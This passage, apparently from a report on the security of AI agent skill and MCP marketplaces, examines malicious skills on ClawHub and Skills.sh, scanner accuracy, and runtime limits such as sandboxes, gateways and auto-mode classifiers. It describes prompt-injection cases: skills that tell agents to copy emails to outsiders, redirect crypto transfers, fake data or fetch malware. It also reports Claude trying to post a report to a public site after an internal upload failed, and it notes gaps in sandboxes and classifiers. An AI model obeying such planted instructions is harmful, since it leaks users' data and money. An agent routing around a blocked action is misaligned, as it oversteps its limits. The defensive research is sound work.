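Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, or about one in eight, referred to outside sources of instructions classed as untrusted. Those skills had 6.7 million installations in total. Most of the sources are probably harmless, but a reviewer can't know what they will contain next month, and pinning the skill to a reviewed version doesn't stop them from changing.

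Chrome dealt with the equivalent problem by banning extensions from running code that wasn't in the reviewed package. The same ban would be hard to apply to agents, because any text they read can work like code, and an agent that couldn't read new text would be of little use.

With a remote MCP server, the user has no copy of the code to pin. The provider can change what the server's functions do at any time, and a marketplace that has already reviewed the server has no simple way to detect the change.

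### How one tool can change the use of another

The model's context contains the descriptions of all installed skills, even those the current task doesn't need. An instruction in a note-taking skill's description could therefore make the agent add a certain address to every message it sends through a non-malicious email server. A phone's sandbox prevents the equivalent, such as a torch app changing whom the email app writes to.

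A reviewer who examined the email server would find nothing wrong with it. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the agent acts for more than one party and may mix them up. Li and colleagues add that a reviewer who reads a skill's main instructions closely but skims its header neglects the part that the agent loads every time.

Many agents also read a file of standing instructions when they start. A skill that can write to that file can leave instructions there that remain after the user removes the skill, so recalling the skill would not undo them.

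### Trust in Agent Plugins 1.0

Agent programs used to have their own plugin formats, so developers had to repackage the same skill or server for each one. On August 6, 2026, a committee from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a shared format called Agent Plugins 1.0. Google joined the same day, according to *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026). Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and several other products as supporting the format at launch.

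The Agent Plugins specification bans passwords and keys inside plugins and requires connections to remote servers to be encrypted. An agent program must also reject any path to a packaged file that leads outside the plugin's own folder, but this rule covers only how the program finds the plugin's files. According to the specification, such rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so once a local server is running, it can open the user's other files unless something else stops it.

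Every plugin has a manifest, but its only required fields are a name and the format version. The author's name and the plugin's own version number are optional, and the specification does not require anyone to verify the author. None of the manifest's ten permitted fields is for the access the plugin needs. An agent program can define extra fields, but other programs will ignore them.

The format leaves most other decisions about trust to the makers of agent programs. The Agent Plugins guide for these makers lists marketplaces, permission prompts, trust policy and sandboxing among what the format does not prescribe. Kirschner (2026), one of the format's core maintainers, adds the publisher's identity and digital signatures to that list in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, and describes finding a package and trusting it as separate problems.

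A file format can reasonably leave out a sandbox, because an agent in a data centre and one on a laptop need different limits, and only the program that runs the plugin can enforce them. However, the format could have required each plugin to list the access it needs and left enforcement to the agent programs. Without such a list, a program that tries to apply least privilege has to guess what the plugin needs, and a reviewer can't check whether the plugin does more than it declared. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of skills. As a result, a plugin may be well contained in one agent program and have unrestricted access to the user's files in another.

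### Familiar problems on a large scale

In other ways, agent tools have the same problems as packages and browser extensions. One skill marketplace accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. Attackers can give a malicious skill a name close to that of a popular one, or inflate its download count. They can also target the agent, which chooses among installed skills by their descriptions, by writing a description that makes the model more likely to choose their skill.

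Attackers can also hijack an honest developer's account and send out a harmful update. The user's approval applies to the skill rather than to a particular version, so it also covers the update. Red Hat found that Claude Code plugins had no version pinning and no hash to check, and that reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was in the developer's repository at that moment. Pinning and waiting periods would help, as they do with npm, at least for the files in the package.

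The marketplaces have grown quickly. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* listed 1,522,971 skills on September 23, 2026, less than a year after Anthropic introduced the format. That is about three-quarters of the number of apps in Apple's App Store, but the comparison overstates the directory's size, since a skill can be a single page of text and many of those listed are probably near-copies of others.

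There are fewer MCP servers. AgentMarketIndex counted 78,140 on December 5, 2026, nearly all from the protocol's official registry (*MCP servers ranked by measured installs*). Just over 10,000 were available as connectors for Claude in November, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026). Use is growing faster still. ChatGPT users' agents called MCP functions 98 times as often in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

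Most of these servers have few known users. AgentMarketIndex could measure installations for only 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the 99 million installations over 30 days. These figures count downloads rather than people, and many downloads probably come from automated systems. But they suggest that, as on npm, hijacking one popular tool could do more harm than publishing thousands of obscure malicious ones.

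## How well has review worked in marketplaces for agent tools?

The best-documented case is ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026, and its users connected it to their email, calendars and private messages. ClawHub opened with little review and added scanners only after attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills.

### ClawHub's first weeks

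OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 published between January 31 and February 2. On February 2, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also warned of hundreds of malicious skills.

Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at about the same time and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. All but six seemed to belong to one campaign. The campaign's skills offered features like video summaries or cryptocurrency tracking, but their professional-looking documentation told users to first install another program, which was malware. The Mac version stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

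The 335 skills in the campaign used nearly identical tactics, so a reviewer who had caught one could probably have found most of the others by looking for similar instructions. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double the earlier number. ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%.

ClawHub was also slow to remove some malicious skills. Researchers at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, and eight of these were still available on February 5, when the researchers published *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026).

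After these early reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, and blocked downloads of any skill flagged as malicious.

### What got past the new scanners

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that people could still download. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. Five is far fewer than the hundreds found in February, probably in part because of the scanners. But Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a miss rate.

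Two of the five posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a service for traders, and installed a program that steals data from Macs. Their instructions followed the same pattern as those in over 300 skills from the February campaign, but the malware and the server it came from were new. ClawHub's checks passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The checks may have been better at recognising known malware than at recognising a known way of delivering it.

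Another skill, omnicogg, delivered the same malware as the February campaign, from a server that researchers had already identified. VirusTotal passed it, apparently because its scanners did not process the whole package. The security company JFrog had publicly described this skill in March, yet it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed it without a scanner by following up JFrog's report.

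On June 1 ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. An extra scanner should catch some malware that existing scanners miss, but tests reported by The Hacker News suggest that a persistent attacker can get a skill past the scanners of several marketplaces by revising it until it passes.

In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis. Some of the skills Acronis counted may be the ones researchers had found earlier in the year.

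### Malicious skills without malicious code

The other two skills that Unit 42 found did not install malware at all.

One of them, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and to recommend products using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, for example to promote whichever products paid the most that week.

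Many honest comparison websites also earn commissions, but money-radar presented its publisher's adverts as the agent's own advice, and a user who asks her agent which bank to choose probably expects an impartial answer. A malware scanner would not flag this, though a person who read the instructions could have noticed the order to always use the commission links.

The other skill, letssendit, got agents to join the launch of a meme token, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate. Each agent sent money to the operator's digital wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could sell at the higher price and leave those buyers with the losses.

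Unit 42 gives no figure for how much money either skill made. The potential victims of letssendit include people who bought the token without ever having used OpenClaw, so choosing skills more carefully couldn't have protected them.

Many malicious skills now consist only of text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills that people and organisations had submitted to the service. VirusTotal classified 6,637 as malicious, and 62% of these contained no malicious code. One skill told the agent to send a hidden copy of every email it wrote to an outside address. Another made the agent report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, regardless of the data.

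In February, by contrast, all 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed contained malicious code, and 91% also contained instructions meant to manipulate the agent. Attackers may have moved towards plain text because it is easier to write and harder for ordinary malware scanners to detect. But the two groups of researchers collected and classified skills differently, which could also explain much of the difference.

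Only 90 (1.4%) of the malicious skills that VirusTotal found hid their instructions from human readers. In most of the others, a reviewer who opened the files could see the harmful instruction, even if the author had made it look routine. Human review could therefore catch many of these skills if the reviewer reads the same raw text as the agent, rather than a formatted version.

### Vulnerable, suspicious or malicious?

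Estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from over a quarter to about one in 600, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count vulnerable skills, which have a weakness that could lead to harm, though their authors may be honest. Others count suspicious skills, which a scanner has flagged. Still others count malicious skills, which are meant to do harm. Someone usually has to read a skill closely or run it to be sure it is malicious.

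The highest of these estimates comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, who scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. They defined vulnerability broadly to include deliberate attacks, careless programming and merely risky patterns. A skill would count if it requested more access than it needed or relied on other software without pinning the version.

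Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that the researchers considered severe, including some that strongly suggested malicious intent. Even that figure may include legitimate skills. Two-thirds of the skills for security testing had a vulnerability by the researchers' definition, but such skills often contain attack code because users need it to test their own systems. On the other hand, the researchers excluded 7,353 skills whose files were no longer online, and some of those may have disappeared because they were malicious.

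A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a skill that regularly downloaded new versions of its instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues pointed out that the site's operator, or presumably anyone who broke into the site, could use these updates to take control of its 1.5 million users' agents. They did not accuse the operator of planning to do so.

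The lowest estimate comes from a study that ran skills to see what they did. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the study's researchers collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious in a contained environment, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. That count is best read as a minimum, because a malicious skill may do nothing harmful during a test, and the researchers didn't run the other 94,000.

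The largest sample is from the security company ESET, which analysed about 900,000 skills. ESET classified around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | any vulnerability, including honest mistakes | 26.1% |
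| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | severe patterns | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | critical security issues | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Koi | 2,857, all from ClawHub | malicious | 11.9% |
| ESET | about 900,000 | suspicious | 2.8% |
| ESET | about 900,000 | malicious | 0.3% |
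| Study described by Pandey and colleagues | 98,380 | malicious, confirmed by running them | 0.16% |

Koi's figure for malicious skills is much higher than the others because it describes ClawHub during an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ClawHub in the same week and confirmed far fewer, but they hadn't had time to check by hand everything their scanner flagged. Across all marketplaces, probably fewer than 1% of skills are malicious most of the time, although the share can rise sharply in a new marketplace with little review.

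None of these figures measures how many people a malicious skill reached.

### Why the scanners disagree

The marketplaces' own scanners give much more alarming results. In March 2026, they flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). The paper's dataset contains 238,180 different skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub.

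Much of the roughly eightfold gap between ClawHub's and SkillsDirectory's figures for dangerous skills seems to come from the different scanners each marketplace used. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 17% and 14% of them, respectively. A scanner they built on a language model found a larger difference, flagging 39% and 27%. ClawHub's skills may well be riskier, since 44% of them include scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere.

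The scanners also flag different skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and 8,402 of these were flagged by at least one scanner. Of the flagged skills, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and only 33 skills were flagged by all five.

This is partly because, as with packages, honest and malicious skills can do the same things. A skill that publishes websites may need the user's login details for a hosting service, and a malicious skill would read the same details to steal them. Some scanners flag any access to login details, while others look for further signs of theft.

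Holzbauer and colleagues tried giving a scanner more information. They took 2,887 cases in which both the Cisco scanner and their own had flagged a skill, and had a language model compare the skill with the rest of its GitHub project. The website skill would look less suspicious if the project's documentation explained why it needed those login details. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious afterwards. Two researchers also checked a small random sample by hand and judged all 18 projects that were still online to be harmless.

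The 0.52% is a share of the flagged skills tested, not of all skills. The test also left out ClawHub, where the worst known attacks had taken place, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project for comparison. And an attacker can copy an honest project and hide a malicious skill in it. Still, the results suggest that most of the scanners' warnings were false alarms.

The comparison cost about one cent per skill. At that price, checking the roughly 1.5 million skills in Vercel's directory would cost about $15,000.

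So many false alarms make the real ones hard to find, as in package registries, and users may learn to ignore a warning that appears on nearly half of all skills.

It is harder to find out how much malware the scanners miss, because someone has to examine the skills they passed. Pandey and colleagues did this on a small scale. In July and August 2026, they scanned 6,309 moderately popular skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, and classified about one in twenty as a threat. Reviewers then read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the scan had classified as harmless, and found no malicious skills among them.

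This is encouraging, but a sample of 140 is too small to show that misses are very rare. The researchers calculate that as many as 2.1% of the roughly 6,000 skills that passed could be malicious, which would be more than 120 skills.

### Tools that change after review

Some agent tools became harmful only after people had started using them. An early example was postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through a commercial service called Postmark. Postmark, the company, had nothing to do with the package. The first fifteen versions did what they were supposed to, but a new version in September 2025 began secretly copying every email to an outside address.

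Pinning would have protected someone who stayed on an earlier version, but it would not have helped in a June 2026 experiment by the security firm AIR, because the skill itself never changed.

AIR made a skill that claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill directed agents to follow the setup instructions on a website AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's real instructions. AIR then submitted the skill to a well-known GitHub collection of 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR changed the website to direct agents to download and run a script.

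All the scanners AIR tested had marked the skill as safe. They examined the files in the package but not the website it depended on. Even a scanner that read the website would have found nothing wrong until AIR changed the site.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. AIR is the only source for that figure, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills and used the experiment to promote it. Other parts of the story have better support, since *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the proposal, its review and the skill's main file on GitHub.

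The script sent AIR only the user's email address, so the experiment did little harm. But AIR ran it on the agents of people who had not agreed to take part, whereas the Jekyll researchers installed their app only on their own phones.

A real attack followed within weeks. An attacker copied the whole GitHub project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the copied skills were harmless when they appeared on Skills.sh on July 5, 2026. On July 11, the attacker added instructions that made agents download a program designed to steal login details. By the end of that day, one of the skills was eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

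The skills stayed on Skills.sh until August 2. Zenity had noticed them the day before, while running a large batch of skills in a contained environment to see what they did. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but people who had already installed one had to delete it themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

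By then the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installations of these skills. The number of victims was probably far lower, because the figure adds up the counts for several skills that referred to one another, can count the same person many times, and includes some installations from before the skills became malicious. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected. Zenity (2026) announced the findings alongside its own service for analysing skills, so it had some reason to emphasise the larger number.

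The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Outsiders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, compared with three weeks for the skills. The packages and skills were part of one campaign and tried to steal the same kind of data, so the two marketplaces can be compared unusually directly.

PyPI's advantage may come from the security companies and volunteers who have spent years building scanners for its packages. It may also have helped that the packages contained the program that did the stealing, while the skills contained only an instruction to download it. That instruction was in a secondary file that the agent opened when it needed to install Paperclip. The method that Holzbauer and colleagues tested might not have caught the skills either, since most of the project around them was copied from a legitimate one.

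### Open and curated marketplaces

These marketplaces list skills in very different ways. Skills.sh adds a skill to its index when someone installs it from GitHub using the marketplace's own program, unless that person has turned off usage reporting. It has no separate submission step. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions. Both mostly link to files on GitHub, while ClawHub keeps its own copy of each skill.

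Linking is also risky because, if a developer abandons a project and changes their GitHub name, somebody else may be able to register the old name and take over the link. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that attackers could have hijacked this way, including one that had been downloaded over 2,000 times. The researchers registered the names themselves to keep attackers from using them, and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies, as ClawHub does. A stored copy would also have kept the Paperclip skills harmless until the marketplace accepted an update, giving it a chance to check the new instructions.

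Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh, while 13.4% of all the skills they examined had at least one. This is weak evidence that selecting skills makes a marketplace safer, because it compares the most popular skills on one marketplace with nearly everything on another, and the researchers warn against using it to judge the two marketplaces. Popularity doesn't guarantee safety either, since five months later the malicious Paperclip skills were trending on Skills.sh.

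AIR's skill got into a collection of only 156 skills even though a person had to approve it. The maintainers could have asked why a skill for a Google product took its instructions from a website that didn't belong to Google. But people who maintain a free collection may not have time to check every link, and they may think more about whether a skill is useful than whether it is safe.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest combining scanners with human review. A marketplace would hold back any skill with a critical warning until a person had looked at it. On ClawHub in early February, this would have meant reviewing 534 skills. At ten minutes each, that is about 90 hours, or a few weeks of work for one person. If scanners flagged the same share of 1.5 million skills, the reviews would take about 33,500 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay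 for that, but volunteers probably couldn't do it, and reviewers would have to look again whenever a skill changed.

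## How well does runtime enforcement work for agent tools?

If marketplaces can't afford to review every skill and every change to one, agents need runtime limits for the harmful tools that get through.

### Four places to put a limit

Suppose the note-taking plugin's local MCP server tries to upload a file where the user's other programs store passwords and login keys. A limit could go around the server's process or the whole agent, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or on the credentials.

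Restricting the server's process works like sandboxing an app on a phone. If the sandbox includes the notes folder but not the password file, the server can't open the password file. Even if it could, a network limit could stop it from sending the contents to an unknown address.

But the server may not have to open the file itself. One of its function descriptions could contain an instruction to read the password file and email it, and the agent might do so with its own file and email functions, which are outside the server's enclosure. To prevent this, the user can run the entire agent program in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, and leave the password file out of it. The container also encloses every tool the agent starts there, but it doesn't isolate the tools from one another, so the note-taking server can reach whatever the user put in the container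 for other tools.

A gateway is a program that relays the agent's calls to its MCP servers. It can check each call against a list of what the user has permitted and refuse, for example, an email to a stranger with the password file attached. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2025) recommend gateways to organisations because one program can then apply the same rules to every server. All three work for companies, including MintMCP, so they may have a commercial interest in such controls. A gateway can't stop a local server from opening the password file and contacting the server's developer directly, because neither step is a call from the agent.

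Limiting credentials makes them less useful to a thief. The plugin could get a key to the user's calendar account that only allows reading and expires after an hour, instead of a permanent one. Claude Code can also hide keys from the commands it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox swaps in the real key only for requests to servers the user has approved. If the plugin's transcription script uploaded a file protected this way, the thief would get the placeholder. Ordinary passwords in the file would still need other protection, because they work until the user changes them.

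### AgentBound

AgentBound, a research system modelled on Android, runs each MCP server's process in a container (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *AgentBound*, 2026). Each server has a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, and the container blocks everything else.

The manifest uses a fixed vocabulary of fewer than 20 capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. To compile this vocabulary, the researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature and matched each with Android permissions. They then dropped permissions that make sense only on phones and added some that desktop programs need, such as access to environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep keys.

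Existing MCP servers don't come with such manifests, so AgentBound uses language models to write them. GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, and GPT-5 checks the drafts against the code and merges them. The researchers did this for 296 popular servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, at a total cost of $99.25.

The researchers then asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. Most didn't reply. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it, which gives the paper's accuracy figure of 80.9%. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual capabilities, but many of those decisions were easy because hardly any server needs capabilities such as microphone access. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

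In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of mistake because people notice it.

A manifest alone restricts little, since 83% of the 296 servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files. Most of the protection comes from the next step, when the user approves a particular folder, decides whether the server may change files there, and approves the web addresses it may contact. A developer can list an address in advance if it never changes. If the agent requests a kind of access the manifest doesn't include, AgentBound stops.

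AgentBound runs each server in its own container, which holds only the approved folders and environment variables. It looks up the IP addresses of the approved websites and sets a firewall to block all other traffic. It applies these network rules only after downloading and installing the server, so a malicious install script could presumably contact other addresses first. The script still couldn't reach files the user hadn't approved.

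### What AgentBound blocked

In one test, the researchers built a server that tried to steal an SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server sent the key out. When AgentBound blocked only its network access, the server read the key but couldn't send it. When AgentBound also restricted its file access, the server couldn't read the key.

AgentBound was also tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. Judging by the paper's description of each case, it stopped eight, stopped some of the attacks in a ninth, and failed to stop five. For example, it stopped a maps server and a weather server that secretly switched to a different web address, because the firewall didn't allow the new address.

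The runtime enforcement couldn't stop a malicious server that tells the time. Its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a particular wallet whenever the model used a separate, legitimate payment server. The time server did nothing that its own manifest ruled out, and the payment server was allowed to make transfers. The enforcement also couldn't stop an attack on a server with a programming flaw. The flaw let an attacker misuse the server's database, which the server needed for its normal work.

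Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevented every attack that targeted files, networks or other system resources and exceeded the permitted access. That is close to true by definition. The more informative finding is that about a third of these servers could do harm within the permitted access.

The tests also used good manifests. The researchers wrote some by hand and checked the others, and a tester approved the specific permissions. For the maps and weather servers, the manifests came from the original, non-malicious versions. A malicious developer could list their own address in the manifest, and the user would have to notice that it didn't belong.

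AgentBound adds little delay. From the researchers' figures, servers took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, and operations such as reading a file then took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 on Linux. People are unlikely to notice this, because the language model usually takes far longer to respond. Like other sandboxes, AgentBound depends on the software underneath it, so an attacker could escape by exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel or in Docker, which runs the containers.

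### Checking every call

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested limits that apply when an agent calls a function. The benchmark is built on eight rules:

- A tool's description can't grant permission for anything.
- A user's approval doesn't allow an action that no permission covers.
- The system checks which file or account the call will really reach, whatever the caller claims.
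- Each permission belongs to a particular caller.
- Each permission covers particular functions and resources, and can expire or be withdrawn.
- When one tool passes data directly to another, the system checks that the recipient may have that kind of data.
- The system records why it refused a request.
- An approval works only once, for the request that the user approved.

Liu compared five set-ups on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks.

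| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on calls | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Scans, ownership checks and prompts, with every prompt accepted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same, with every high-risk prompt declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| All eight rules, in one central program (HCP) | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| All eight rules, split between a gateway and the service behind it | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

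The perfect scores in the last two rows are not surprising, because Liu designed the attacks around the rules and built both systems to enforce them. But they show that a gateway can enforce the rules as well as a central program can. In the middle rows, a user who accepts every prompt lets most of the attacks through, while one who declines all the risky prompts loses 11 legitimate tasks.

Liu also ran live models on 24 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services, with attackers' instructions planted in the material the models read. GPT-6.1 Sol never tried to follow the instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did what the attackers wanted in four sessions without controls, for example by sending them money. Both rule-based systems blocked every such attempt, but there were only ten.

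Both systems failed in a different test with real MCP servers. An agent with permission to read a secret and to write to a certain file or web address could copy the secret there. Each call was allowed on its own, and neither system tracked where the text had come from.

A stricter set-up prevented the agent from sending anything out after it had read something sensitive. This rule resembles Schneider's example of one that a monitor can enforce. It stopped the leak but also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private file.

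Giving the agent a reference to the secret instead of its text worked better. The agent could pass the reference only to tools that were allowed to receive secrets, so the leak failed and legitimate tasks succeeded. But the agent couldn't display the text even when the user had a good reason to ask for it. The method also failed if the agent already had the text or if nobody had correctly labelled the document as sensitive.

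### Harmless skills with a lot of access

Runtime limits also matter for skills whose authors mean no harm. Pandey and colleagues estimated what each of the 6,309 skills they scanned could do. Half showed signs that they could run shell commands, which let an agent start almost any program on the computer. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could use the network, and 13% could use login details.

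Of the 1,621 skills with the most serious exposure, 1,306, or about four in five, showed no sign of malice, so a reviewer looking only for attackers would pass them. But if an honest skill can read private data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages, an attacker may be able to steal the data by planting instructions in that material. The researchers found 628 skills with this combination. These skills were not necessarily leaking data, but there are few enough for people to check by hand.

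Skills use the access the agent already has, and users get little warning of how much access that is. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header filled in the "allowed-tools" field, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. Li and colleagues described Claude Code as using this field to restrict skills. Pandey and colleagues, citing Anthropic's more recent documentation, report that it only removes permission prompts for the listed functions and leaves the rest available. A developer who lists too much therefore removes prompts that might have protected the user.

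The study also shows why a marketplace can't work out the right limits from a test run alone. Half the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but the researchers recorded only about one in twelve doing so in test runs. Reading the files, running the skill, or both flagged 3,339 skills as risky, but only 978 were flagged by both methods. Test runs miss code that they don't trigger, while reading the files can suggest access that the skill never uses.

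The researchers' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. The researchers also had trouble separating what a skill did from what the agent running it would have done anyway.

### What Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw do by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic says it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Sandboxed commands can change files in the current project and a temporary folder, and they need approval to contact a new server. They can read most files on the computer, including those with login details unless the user blocks access to them.

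The note-taking plugin's transcription script would run inside this sandbox. It could read the password file but would need approval to upload it to an unknown server. The plugin's local MCP server would run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so it could read and upload the file. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

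The sandbox has other gaps. It doesn't work directly on Windows, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. The network limit checks the server's name but normally not the content of encrypted traffic, so a user who approves a site where anyone can post files has also approved a way to send data out. However, sandboxed commands can't change Claude Code's own settings or installed skills, which a malicious command could otherwise use to give itself more access later.

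OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is more restrictive by default. According to OpenAI, it runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, usually limited to the current workspace, with network access off. In the common on-request setting, Codex asks before going beyond these limits. The user reviews these requests by default, though another AI agent can handle some of them. Users can also make particular files unreadable, which OpenAI recommends for secrets stored on the computer. This would keep a sandboxed script from reading the password file.

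According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requests approval before an MCP call that the tool itself labels as destructive. This helps when tools are labeled accurately, but a malicious tool could omit the label. OpenAI describes the sandbox as covering model-generated commands, so it may not restrict a local MCP server.

OpenClaw offers much less containment. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running with all the privileges of the person who starts it, with no internal boundary to contain a fault in one of its parts. It can use the shell, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. The paper collects 446 published security advisories about flaws in OpenClaw's code. A high count can partly reflect how many people are looking for flaws, but a flaw in a program with this much access can expose almost everything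 the user has.

### Approving 97% of requests

Agents often rely on the user to approve risky actions when they run without a sandbox or need an exception to one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests much more closely than others.

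Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, the same kind of habituation researchers have described in phone users. People may do better in real life, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

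Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how sandboxing reduces the number of prompts by letting the agent act freely within limits set in advance. According to Inventive HQ's *how to manage permissions and sandboxing*, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts may help people pay attention, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The 84% figure also measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced harm.

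Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier (a program trained to tell safe actions from risky ones) judges each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. In a separate exercise, it missed 12% of the attacks made by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because auto mode lets customers leave its agents running for longer. The company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

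The classifier runs while the agent works, but it is more like a marketplace's scanner than a sandbox. It assesses whether an action looks harmful, so it can block harmless actions or allow harmful ones. A sandbox applies its limits regardless of what the model decides to do, but a classifier can take an action's purpose into account. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a sandbox that allowed connections to the site would not have.

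### When harm looks like the task

Runtime enforcement is hardest when the harmful action is the same kind of action the user wanted. ClawHub's money-radar skill, for instance, gave biased financial advice by recommending products, as an honest adviser also would. An agent that manages email has to read private messages and send new ones, so a limit that prevented it from leaking a message would probably also prevent it from answering one.

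One response is to give the agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. An agent writing up a meeting could get permission to read one recording and one calendar entry and to create one document. A malicious instruction in the recording could still spoil the notes, but couldn't make the agent open the user's email. Claude Code already does something similar in auto mode with the sandbox on. Claude names the servers a command needs, the classifier reviews the list along with the command, and the permission ends when the command does.

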